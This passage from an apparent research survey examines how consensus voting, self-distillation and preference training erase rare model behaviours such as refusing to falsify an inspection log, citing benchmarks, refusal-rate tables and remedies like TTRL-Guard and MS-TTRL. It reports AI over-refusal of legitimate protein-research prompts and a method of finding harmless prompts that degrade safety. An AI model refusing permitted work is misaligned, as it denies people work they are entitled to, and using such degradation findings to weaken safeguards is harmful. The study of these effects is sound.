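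The average lean became more moderate in chains that started at either extreme, but it moved further left in chains that started moderately left-wing and ended up on the left in chains that started moderately right-wing. One explanation is that the models pull every chain towards a mildly left-wing position, much as the mutation model pulls a frequency towards a fixed average. If so, the extreme tweets disappeared because of a shared bias and not simply because they were rare.

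Political lean is a property of text, and the models only had to write tweets like those in their training data, not make decisions. The experiment shows that a viewpoint can fade over generations, but a refusal also depends on the model recognising a situation and acting on it.

### One model or several

Developers could divide the available text among several models instead of training one model on all of it. Hodel and West tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the text the copies had written, then divided it equally among them again. They ran ten rounds with OPT-125m and ten with GPT-2, and measured how well the models predicted real articles.

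A single model did best at first because it had all of the data, but its performance then fell sharply. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four models had the lowest perplexity in both families. Groups of 16 started badly but kept improving. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds and with model size. For OPT-350m, which has almost three times as many parameters, the best number over ten rounds was 16.

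Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, but can learn from a model trained on different articles. Dividing the text may also help because each model then trains on less of it, which does less harm once the text has degraded. In their further checks, the amount of data did not fully explain the benefit. Replacing 10% of the artificial text with real text helped the single model most and so narrowed the gap, but dividing the data still helped in longer chains.

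These results concern average prediction of encyclopedia text, not rare behaviours. Shuffling would spread a behaviour that only one model has to all the successors, at a lower rate. Suppose one of four models always declines to falsify the inspection log, the other three always write the false entry, and all four write equally many answers. Refusals then make up 25% of the pool, and each successor is trained on a random quarter of it. If the successors reproduce the proportions in their data exactly, all four will decline about 25% of the time.

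The overall share of refusals is unchanged, but the refusals used to come from a minority of the models and now make up a minority of each successor's answers. A vote among the first model's answers would always have kept the refusal. A vote among 15 answers from any one of the successors would remove it about 98% of the time.

The same mixing can spread knowledge. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) gave three copies of OPT-350m different private data. Two received different sets of science questions, and the third received grade-school mathematics problems. For 15 generations, each model trained on a mixture of its private data, public books and text written by all three models. The researchers varied the proportions.

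When half the data came from the models, each model improved on subjects that its own private data did not cover. In one comparison, a model's average loss on another model's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, the same as the loss of the model that specialised in it, so the typical probability it gave to the right next token rose from about 5% to about 14%. When all the data came from the models, errors increased.

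The models also became more alike, because a model that catches up with a specialist no longer differs from it in that specialty. Vu and colleagues analyse the process in linear models. After some exchange, each model's expected estimate is a weighted combination of the estimates implied by all the models' private data, even though the models never share that data. If the weights become the same for every model, the models converge on a consensus.

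The models' errors became similar in size during the experiment, but two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers. In some of the half-and-half versions, each model also continued to train on its private data in every generation, which may have helped it keep its speciality. A model whose refusals came only from its initial training would not have this continued training to help preserve them.

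### Training against the losing side of a debate

In these exchanges, a minority answer still enters the training data in proportion to its frequency. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, train models to avoid it. Their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment or MACA, is the most direct published case of training against a minority. It works as follows:

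1. Three copies of a model answer a problem separately.
2. Each copy reads the others' reasoning and answers again.
3. The most common final answer becomes the consensus.
4. Responses that reach the consensus become preferred examples, and the others become rejected examples.

Samanta and colleagues compared several ways of training on the result. The simplest only imitates the preferred responses. Another uses agreement with the consensus as a reward. A third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ and maximises

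log σ(β × [log(new(y⁺)/old(y⁺)) − log(new(y⁻)/old(y⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β again controls how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. The value rises when the preferred response becomes more probable, and also when the rejected one becomes less probable.

The table shows how often a single attempt by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right on three mathematics collections.

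| Collection | Before | Imitation | Reward | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 22.9% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 46.0% |
| GSM8K | 57.9% | 42.1% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| MathQA | 29.7% | 30.8% | 33.1% | 51.2% |

Imitating the winning side barely helped on two datasets and hurt performance on the third, so most of this model's gain seems to have come from contrasting the winners with the losers. Results varied more for the other three models. For Phi-4B, the reward worked better than DPO on MATH and MathQA.

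Many of the losing responses may have been unfinished. The researchers limited each response to 256 tokens, and in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model the share of responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6% after training. The gains persisted when they removed the limit, so learning to be brief does not fully explain them. In the same model, the share of debates that were unanimous rose from 13.4% to 43.4% on GSM8K.

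Samanta and colleagues did not report separate results for problems on which the losing side was right, though there may have been many. Before training, the Llama model's debates reached the right answer on only 32.8% of the MATH test problems. If the training problems were similar, the consensus was wrong on about two-thirds of them, and any right answer a copy gave to one of those became a rejected example. For the small Qwen model, 45.6% of debates on GSM8K ended with no two copies in agreement. Breaking such a tie at random would reject a right answer two times in three.

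The overall results suggest that any harm from this was limited. The share of MATH problems that a model solved at least once in 20 attempts rose by as much as 22.4 percentage points, so right answers generally became easier to find. The researchers also repeated the training with the true answers in place of the consensus. With the reward method, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH after a debate was 48.6% when trained on true answers and 44.8% when trained on the consensus. On GSM8K, accuracy was slightly higher with the consensus. An average gain can still include losses on particular problems. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method might amplify existing biases, and they leave better use of the minority's reasoning to future work.

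The arithmetic is less favourable for a refusal. Suppose a model refuses to falsify the log in 40% of its answers, always in the same words, and writes the same false entry in the other 60%. If the three copies never change their answers, two false entries outvote one refusal in 43.2% of debates, and two refusals outvote one false entry in 28.8%. The other debates are unanimous and produce no pairs, so the false entry is the preferred response in 60% of the pairs.

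If training treats all such requests alike and fully minimises the DPO loss, it multiplies the odds of the false entry over the refusal by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58 and refusals fall from 40% to about 1%. Real training would probably stop earlier, and real refusals vary in wording. But the debate could reduce refusals further, because an outnumbered copy may give way, as the models in *Silent Dissent* often did.

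DPO also works on whole responses, so it lowers the probability of the refusal together with the stated reason for it. A model trained this way could become less likely to mention the next shift at all. No one has yet run MACA on requests that a model might refuse.

### A simulated market

A group can lose most of its variety without any training. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same sum with five-digit numbers. New agents, with rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt.

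Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. In the "token" market, it paid one unit for every token it wrote, and wrong answers cost nothing. At first, the average agent wrote 309 tokens per answer, so it lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth. In the "accuracy" market, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 units. A neutral version used no money, and two randomly chosen agents left in each round. The researchers ran each version ten times.

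| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Founders with surviving descendants | Share of the largest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 1.3 | 93% |
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 5.1 | 47% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 6.7 | 32% |

The last two columns are averages. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. Turnover was almost the same, at 1.99 agents replaced per round in the token market and two in the neutral version, so it does not explain the difference. But parents in the markets came only from the five most profitable agents, while parents in the neutral version came from the whole population. Drawing parents from a smaller group would concentrate descent in fewer founders to some extent, even if profits were pure luck.

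The change in behaviour is clearer evidence of selection. Token use per answer fell from 309 to 160 in that market, while it rose slightly in the neutral version. Accuracy collapsed, although nothing in the market penalised accuracy, because agents that wrote less also did less of the working that a long multiplication needs. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they could not have planned these changes.

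A principled refusal could disappear from a group in the same way. If explaining a refusal takes more tokens than filling in the log, a market that charges for tokens would put the refusal at a disadvantage even though nobody objected to it. A refusal could also disappear because the agent that made it was expensive for some other reason and left no descendants.

The agents inherited only prompts, and the underlying model's weights never changed. The population lost a disposition to work carefully that depended on its instructions, so an operator could restore it by going back to an early prompt. If training had removed the disposition from the model itself, the operator would need to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

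## Observations of released models

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what each model learned from. The makers of released models usually keep those choices private, so outsiders can measure only the result. Olmo 3, a family of open models, is an exception because its makers published the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

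Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used these copies to trace when the model's answers became more alike. The study dates from April 2026. It compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, with 16 sampled answers to each prompt. The versions are a base model and three lines that descend from it:

- The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoned answers by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then reinforcement learning followed.
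- The Instruct line began with the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million answers from several sources, including three GPT models. The same two later stages followed.
- The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The main measure of variety is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt. It is zero when all the embeddings are identical. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

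| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line started from the Think model, which had only 38% of its variety left. Fine-tuning on the Instruct data raised this to 62%, recovering a median of 40% of what the Think model had lost. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources in the Instruct data was probably responsible. But that data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning, and any further training might restore some variety to a collapsed model. Later training stages reduced the Instruct line's variety to slightly below the Think line's.

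The Think line lost the most variety on contested or misleading questions. Variety fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics (unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name), and by 79% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute these losses to two teachers being too few to represent the range of perspectives.

On TruthfulQA, a majority vote among 16 answers was less accurate than a single greedy answer for every model, because the models tended to settle on a common misconception. Less variety could have been an improvement on this benchmark, since its questions have correct answers, but these results suggest it was not.

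PRISM has no answer key, and the embeddings don't show which views disappeared. On a separate measure of logical conflict, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. The contradictions might reflect a real range of opinions or just incoherence.

On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety among all the answers and again among only the correct ones, to distinguish the loss of errors from the loss of valid answers. If variety falls in the full set but not among the correct answers, training has removed only errors.

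| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three mathematics collections | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Most of what disappeared on HumanEval was error, while most of what disappeared on IFEval was valid alternatives. Making the same distinction for refusals would require judging which ones were justified.

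The losses also make later voting less useful. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24% but the Think model's by only 0.4%, because the Think model's answers were nearly all the same. If a refusal disappeared during fine-tuning, it would not be among the answers put to a vote.

Telling the Think models to answer without reasoning did not restore variety, which suggests that the loss is in the weights and not in the reasoning format. The RL-Zero models, which skipped the early stages, preserved variety but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

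### Preference training and mode collapse

DPO, a form of preference training, removed 23 points of variety from the Instruct line but only four from the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO has more effect when the preferred and rejected answers are very different. The Instruct model still gave unusual answers that DPO could suppress, whereas the Think model's answers were already close to its typical one. This explanation fits the figures, but the study did not test it separately.

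Preference training can also use a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared six reward models' scores for 750 answers with 25 human ratings of each answer. The scores matched the ratings less well when people rated answers about equally or disagreed about them. A reward model may therefore favour one of two answers that people like equally. Under the formula for reward training, a weak KL penalty can turn even a tiny difference in reward into near-certainty that the trained model will give the favoured answer.

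Part of this drop is statistical, because any judge's scores correlate less with human ratings when the answers are similar in quality. The result shows that reward models are unreliable in close cases, but not that they systematically favour the more common answer.

### Similarity between models from different makers

Most of Jiang and colleagues' study concerns similarity between models. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

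These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but they are a poor comparison because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

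In the original study, 61% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity score above 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

The re-evaluation also corrects the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors for time and saw two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original project's answers by content and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. In their own 750 answers from 15 newer models, they found a river in 80.5% and a long tail of other images. Much of that tail came from five models that listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared in an answer with only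 one metaphor, so a procedure that kept one metaphor per answer could easily lose them.

Neither study compared the models with people, who have also long described time as a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for single words. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models. The October version covers 105, and each model answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

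The census also compares the models with people, using a study in which American undergraduates listed examples of categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first responses in 18 of 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it appeared in only three of 828 model answers. The gap is large, although the comparison is imperfect because the students wrote lists and did so around 2004.

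Some models did give unusual answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, so gouda was a minority answer by model. WizardLM-2 was among the five most unusual models under ordinary sampling but the most conventional under greedy decoding, so its unusual answers were mostly minority answers by sample. A vote within each model would keep gouda but remove much of WizardLM-2's variety, and a vote across all the models would probably remove both.

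Answers became more conventional over successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases, but several of the latest Claude models gave less conventional answers than earlier ones. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

### Refusals on identical prompts

Models that name the same tree can still differ widely in what they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts came in sets of three, with similar tasks but different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use). The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models.

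| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | under 1% |

Seven of the 19 models refused more than half of the dual-use prompts. If each model had one vote, based on its average refusal rate, refusing would lose 12 to 7. Refusing is not always right here, because these prompts describe legitimate research. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim, and on those refusing would win 11 to 8. Four of the 11 votes would come from Claude models, so the result would be an 8 to 8 tie if only one Claude model were included. The outcome of a vote across models depends heavily on which models the developer includes.

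Two successive versions of a model can behave almost identically and the next one quite differently. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the same majority decision on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that both earlier versions had accepted, and accepted none that they had refused. Of those 23 prompts, 21 concerned harmless targets, so the extra refusals mostly hindered legitimate research.

These figures describe the service a user gets, which may include filters outside the model. Nearly all of the Claude refusals (99.8%) had the same reason label, and Weidener and colleagues think a filter with a few standard responses may explain this. If so, the change in Opus 4.7 may partly reflect a new filter rather than a new disposition in the model.

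Other comparisons of model versions found that refusals became rarer in some model families and more common in others, which a general loss of refusals over time would not explain. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that mistaken refusals became rarer in later Llama and Qwen models but more common in Gemma 2 than in the first Gemma models. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

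Refusal rates also don't show whether a model gives reasons. In the tests by Li and colleagues, from August 2026, 70% of non-compliant answers gave an ethical reason and 23% gave none. Llama 3.1 8B complied with the fewest harmful prompts (8%), but gave no reason in 77% of its refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. The three models that mostly refused without a reason were older than the others tested.

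Models differ even more widely when a request sets one value against another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote more than 300,000 such requests and scored how strongly 12 models favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to force a choice, so disagreement is probably much rarer in ordinary use.

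*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) measured something closer to a principled refusal: how often six models, when pressured to compromise on a value, refused but offered an alternative consistent with that value. Claude Opus did so on 91% of the items and GPT-5 on 89%, compared with 23% for Gemini and 12% for Llama. Most pairs of models differed significantly.

### A refusal found in only two models

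The best-documented case of a principled refusal that few models make is in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* by Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked more than 25 model versions to rate the scientific credibility of a claim from 0 to 100. The claim used real evolutionary concepts to support unfounded conclusions about ethnic groups and migration. Most models gave it a low score, and only two ever declined to score it.

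Claude Opus 4.1 declined to score the claim in all 15 runs on its website, on the grounds that a score would lend it scientific credibility. Through the API, the interface for programmers, the same version gave a score of 25 in every run. GPT-5.1 Chat declined in 9 of 40 runs through the API, and one of those responses called the claim's framing scientifically unsupported and socially harmful.

The website version of Opus 4.1 usually refused when most other models did not, so a vote among its own answers would keep the refusal. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in only a minority of its own answers. If a developer sorted those answers only into "declined" and "gave a score", refusal would win a vote among 15 answers about 1% of the time.

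Scarso and colleagues report that both refusals became less frequent in the next version. The evidence is good for GPT-5.2 Chat, which refused in none of 20 runs. At its predecessor's refusal rate, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The evidence for Claude is weaker. Opus 4.1 declined on the website but not through the API, and Opus 4.5 did not decline through the API either. The later model tested on the website, Opus 4.6, did not decline, but the refusal may have disappeared before Opus 4.6 or with it. The difference between website and API also suggests that hidden instructions or filters may have produced the refusal. The makers published no explanation, and nothing connects either loss to training on consensus answers.

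### Why the cause remains unclear

Models may give similar answers because they learned from the same human writing, because preference training narrowed their answers, because they had the same teacher models, or because they trained on text from earlier models. Several of these explanations may apply to the same model, so finding that two models are similar does little to show which ones are correct.

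Human writing probably explains part of the similarity. Parikh found that the base versions of several open models each already ranked the most common answer first, among a handful of likely candidates, in 56% to 68% of categories. But word frequency alone does not explain the similarity. Choosing among the models' answers in proportion to how common each word is in general text would give the top answer an average share of 12%, compared with the 63% observed.

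Later training clearly reduces the variety of answers further. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning, then only to 58% after DPO. Some of the first increase may come from the model learning to answer in a single word. DPO had a larger effect on the Instruct line in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, so the effect of preference training seems to depend on the model and the measure.

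The effects of shared teachers and model-written text are harder to assess. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3-0324, a version of its V3 model, on output from its reasoning model R1. V3-0324 gave the same answer eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. DeepSeek-V3.2, which descends from the same base model and also has model-written reasoning in its training history, did so in only seven categories. Learning from another model therefore doesn't always make answers uniform.

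The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose the word "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned version chose it in 27 of 198. In the fine-tuning data, Parikh found model-written examples of a random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The habit may have come from them, but the word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Parikh proposes a test, not yet run, that would train an open base model with and without the model-written examples containing the word to see whether the habit disappears.

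Developers seldom disclose how they train their models, and Jiang and colleagues write that the causes of similarity between models remain unclear because training details are proprietary. None of these studies measured how much of a released model's training data was selected by voting or other tests of agreement. Controlled experiments have shown that self-distillation can reduce the variety of correct solutions and that models trained on one another's outputs can become more alike, but they don't show how much either process affected released models.

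## Trials of ways to keep a rare behaviour

Training a model on the answers that win a vote can eliminate right answers that lose it, and researchers have tried several ways to prevent this. Nearly all the trials used mathematics or logic problems. Whether a remedy would also protect a refusal depends on how its rule works.

The simplest change is to take more answers per vote. Wang and colleagues compared votes of 16, 32 and 64 answers on AMC problems and found that larger votes made the pseudo-labels and the training steadier. But a larger vote also makes an answer that is truly in the minority more certain to lose, so other remedies change which answers earn a reward.

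### Changing the rewards for a vote

TTRL-Guard, which Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, gives some losing answers a small reward while the vote is contested:

1. For each problem, the program tracks how often the winning answer has changed over the last five training steps.
2. If it has changed at least twice, the program rewards every losing answer that makes up at least a quarter of the sample, or eight answers out of 32.
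3. If the winner changes less often than that for three steps in a row, the extra reward stops.

This rule gives practically no protection to a refusal that appears in 5% of answers. In a sample of 32 answers, the refusal would appear 1.6 times on average, and it would appear eight or more times in only about one in 7,000 samples.

Even a much more common refusal can go unprotected, because when there are only two possible behaviours, the rule protects only a minority that is already close to winning. Suppose a model declines to falsify the inspection log 30% of the time and writes the same false entry the rest of the time. The refusal usually reaches eight answers out of 32, but it wins fewer than one in 1,000 votes of 64, so the winner almost never changes and the rule stays off. At 40%, the rule would be on for about one step in five, assuming that training had not yet made the refusal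 rarer.

TTRL-Guard also reduces all rewards while the winning answer keeps changing, and it skips most updates on problems where the answer was once contested but has since settled. Across four mathematics collections, the full method raised the average accuracy of three small models by 2.1 to 5.1 percentage points over ordinary test-time reinforcement learning. The minority reward alone raised it by 1.8 to 3.5 points.

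In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of MATH-500 problems that the researchers classed as degraded fell from 53.8% to 24.0%. The doubts about that classification apply here too. The drop also can't all be attributed to the minority reward, because reducing rewards during contested votes cut the share sharply on its own. Lin and colleagues found that the method works best when a model's starting accuracy is about 30% to 70%.

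Another approach is to reward an answer only when agreement is strong. *What If Consensus Lies?*, first published in March 2026, rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and is more than 12.5 percentage points ahead of the next. Otherwise no answer counts as correct. The method also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and come from reasoning with above-average entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

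With two possible behaviours, the leader is more than 12.5 points ahead once it has more than 56.25% of the votes, so the method abstains only if the minority has at least 43.75%. A model that writes the false entry 14 times in 20 would still get a reward for doing so.

When votes are closer, abstaining mostly delays the decision. In a run on AMC problems, the share of answers labelled positive rose during training as the model's answers became more alike. During the delay, learning from other problems may help a right answer overtake the leading wrong answer, but training on other requests may not help a refusal, which could still lose a later vote.

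Selective labelling preserved some rare right answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and tested it on other collections of problems. The model solved 67.5% of AMC problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 54.2% after ordinary voting and 60.2% after selective labelling, so selective labelling avoided a little under half of the loss. It also prevented a collapse in a larger model on Minerva, a collection of science problems.

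With a smaller model, however, selective labelling was less accurate than ordinary voting on Minerva because it abstained too often. The researchers suggest that the model wrote the same physics answer in several forms, which split the votes and kept the answer below the threshold. Refusals worded differently could split the votes in the same way.

Much of the method's benefit came from penalising rare answers. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 8.4% with the full method, 3.9% without the strict rule for rewards and 1.2% without the penalties. The entropy condition spares rare answers that the model gives confidently. It might spare stock refusals, which had low entropy in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, but a refusal that gives an unusual reason could have high entropy and be penalised.

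*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, accepts that both methods make votes less likely to confirm a model's errors, but points out that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

### Judging answers by something other than frequency

A vote can miss a right answer in the sample. *TRUER* (2026) measures how often this happens by comparing the share of questions where at least one of 32 answers is right with the share where the vote is right. It recommends checking whether a popular answer is correct before rewarding it.

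*MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for preserving variety on problems with several valid solutions. It points out that two uses of answer frequency conflict on such problems, because estimating correctness favours common answers and preserving variety favours rare ones. The method uses frequency only for variety, and has the model itself judge correctness.

The model writes eight answers to each problem. It then checks each distinct answer eight times, working backwards from the answer to see whether it fits the facts of the problem. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong and gets no reward. An answer that passes five or six gets a partial reward, and the model checks it again later.

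The reward for an answer that counts as correct is

0.9 + 0.1 × 8/(number of times it appeared among the eight).

An answer that appears once therefore earns 1.7, while one that appears all eight times earns 1.0.

The tasks included finding every causal diagram consistent with some observations, every stack of blocks that matches a view from above, and every logical formula that fits partial data. After training with ordinary voting, Qwen3-8B answered the block problems correctly 99.9% of the time but found 9.1% of the valid solutions, because it kept giving the same one. After training with MS-TTRL, it answered correctly 98.7% of the time and found 57.1% of the valid solutions.

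A simpler remedy would be to accept the two or three most frequent answers instead of only the most frequent one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B. In the table, "right" is the percentage of answers that were valid, and "found" is the average percentage of each problem's valid solutions that the model produced.

| Answers treated as correct | Causal: right | Causal: found | Blocks: right | Blocks: found | Logic: right | Logic: found |
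|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 99.97 | 36.9 | 99.9 | 9.1 | 81.8 | 31.0 |
| Top two | 19.0 | 19.3 | 22.1 | 2.8 | 66.3 | 35.4 |
| Top three | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.1 | 36.8 |
| Those the model judges valid | 93.4 | 46.9 | 97.6 | 27.1 | 87.9 | 46.3 |

Accepting more answers let in rare errors along with rare valid solutions. All four versions also gave larger rewards to rarer answers, so these errors had a disproportionate effect on training. This destroyed the model's accuracy on two of the three tasks, and on the third the model lost accuracy but gained variety. The experiment doesn't show how badly the top-two rule would do without the extra reward for rarity.

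Extra rewards for rarity were also harmful for answers that had not clearly passed the model's checks. On the causal task, giving these answers the same boost as those that had passed cut accuracy from 93.8% to 59.6%, although the share of valid solutions found rose from 45.9% to 49.5%.

MS-TTRL still loses some solutions. On questions such as naming a prime number in a given range, a model trained with MS-TTRL found 44.3% of the valid answers and one trained with ordinary voting found 34.4%, but the untrained model found more than either.

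The method's reliance on the model's own judgement is a more serious problem for refusals. A model that usually writes the false entry might also approve it when asked to check it. It might instead recognise the entry as false when checking, particularly if the prompt quotes the plant's safety code, but no trial has tested this. An early mistake would also be hard to undo, because the method never rechecks an answer it has counted as wrong.

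A check from outside the model avoids some of this circularity. In March 2026, Liao and colleagues proposed having a second model turn the calculations in each attempt into Python code and run it. If the result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt gets five votes instead of one.

Suppose 24 of 64 attempts reach the right answer and the other 40 reach the same wrong one. The test passes 14 of the right attempts and eight of the wrong ones. If each attempt that passes counts as five votes and each one that fails counts as one, the right answer gets 10 + 14 × 5 = 80 votes and the wrong one gets 32 + 8 × 5 = 72, so the minority answer wins even though the test is unreliable.

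The real tests were unreliable too. They classified about three-quarters of attempts correctly, but fewer than 40% of the attempts that passed had the right answer. This may be why extra votes worked better than discarding every attempt that failed.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy was 15.8% with ordinary voting and 20.8% with the method. The gain is only one and a half problems out of 30, but accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and collection. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, where a different program checked the answers, accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after ordinary voting and 78.5% with the tool.

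Python can compute whether 17 × 23 is 391, but there is no comparably simple way to compute whether a model should refuse a request. A program could search the plant's records and report that nobody carried out the pressure test, which is the fact the refusal depends on. A person would still have to supply the rule that a log must not record a test that never happened.

### Keeping original data and screening prompts

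A developer can also keep some original data in every round. According to several theorems about repeated copying, this keeps the error from growing without limit. How much it helps a minority behaviour depends on what the developer does with the rest of the data.

Suppose 10% of each round's training data is original, and 20% of the original answers to requests for a false log entry are refusals. The other 90% comes from the latest model, which declines with probability p. If the developer trains on all of that model's answers, the next model's expected refusal frequency is

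0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × p.

With p at 20%, this comes to 20%, so copying without a vote keeps the average where it was. If the developer instead holds votes among 15 answers and trains on the winners, the frequency becomes

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × f(p),

where f(p) is the chance that refusing wins the vote. Because f(20%) is only 0.4%, the refusal falls to 2.4% after one round. It then almost never wins again, and its frequency settles at about 2%, nearly all of which comes from the original data. Keeping half of the data original would hold it at about 10%.

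This example fits the published theory. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that real data can stabilise repeated training even when people select the model-generated data. But stable training need not preserve the original proportions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) notes that, under such selection, the original distribution is no longer a fixed point (a distribution that the next round would leave unchanged). In the example, 20% is a fixed point under copying, and about 2% is one under voting.

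Retaining original data therefore prevents complete loss of the behaviour, but it can still become ten times rarer. Retention prevents complete loss only if the original data includes such requests and the developer keeps the original answers out of the vote.

Refusals lost through repeated self-distillation need a different remedy, because they may be the majority answer at the start. Mixing in random harmless prompts gave little protection, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest screening the training prompts instead. Their method uses a set of harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer from the original model and an unsafe answer from a model that self-distillation has already damaged. It estimates how much training on a given prompt would make the unsafe answers more probable relative to the safe ones.

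The researchers used this score to find harmless prompts that make a model less safe when it trains on them. On-policy self-distillation on those prompts alone raised compliance with harmful requests from 26% to 70% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 53% in Qwen3. A developer could use the same score to remove such prompts, which the researchers describe as a first, loose safeguard. The developer would need to know in advance which refusals to protect and have a damaged model for comparison.

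### Noticing a loss

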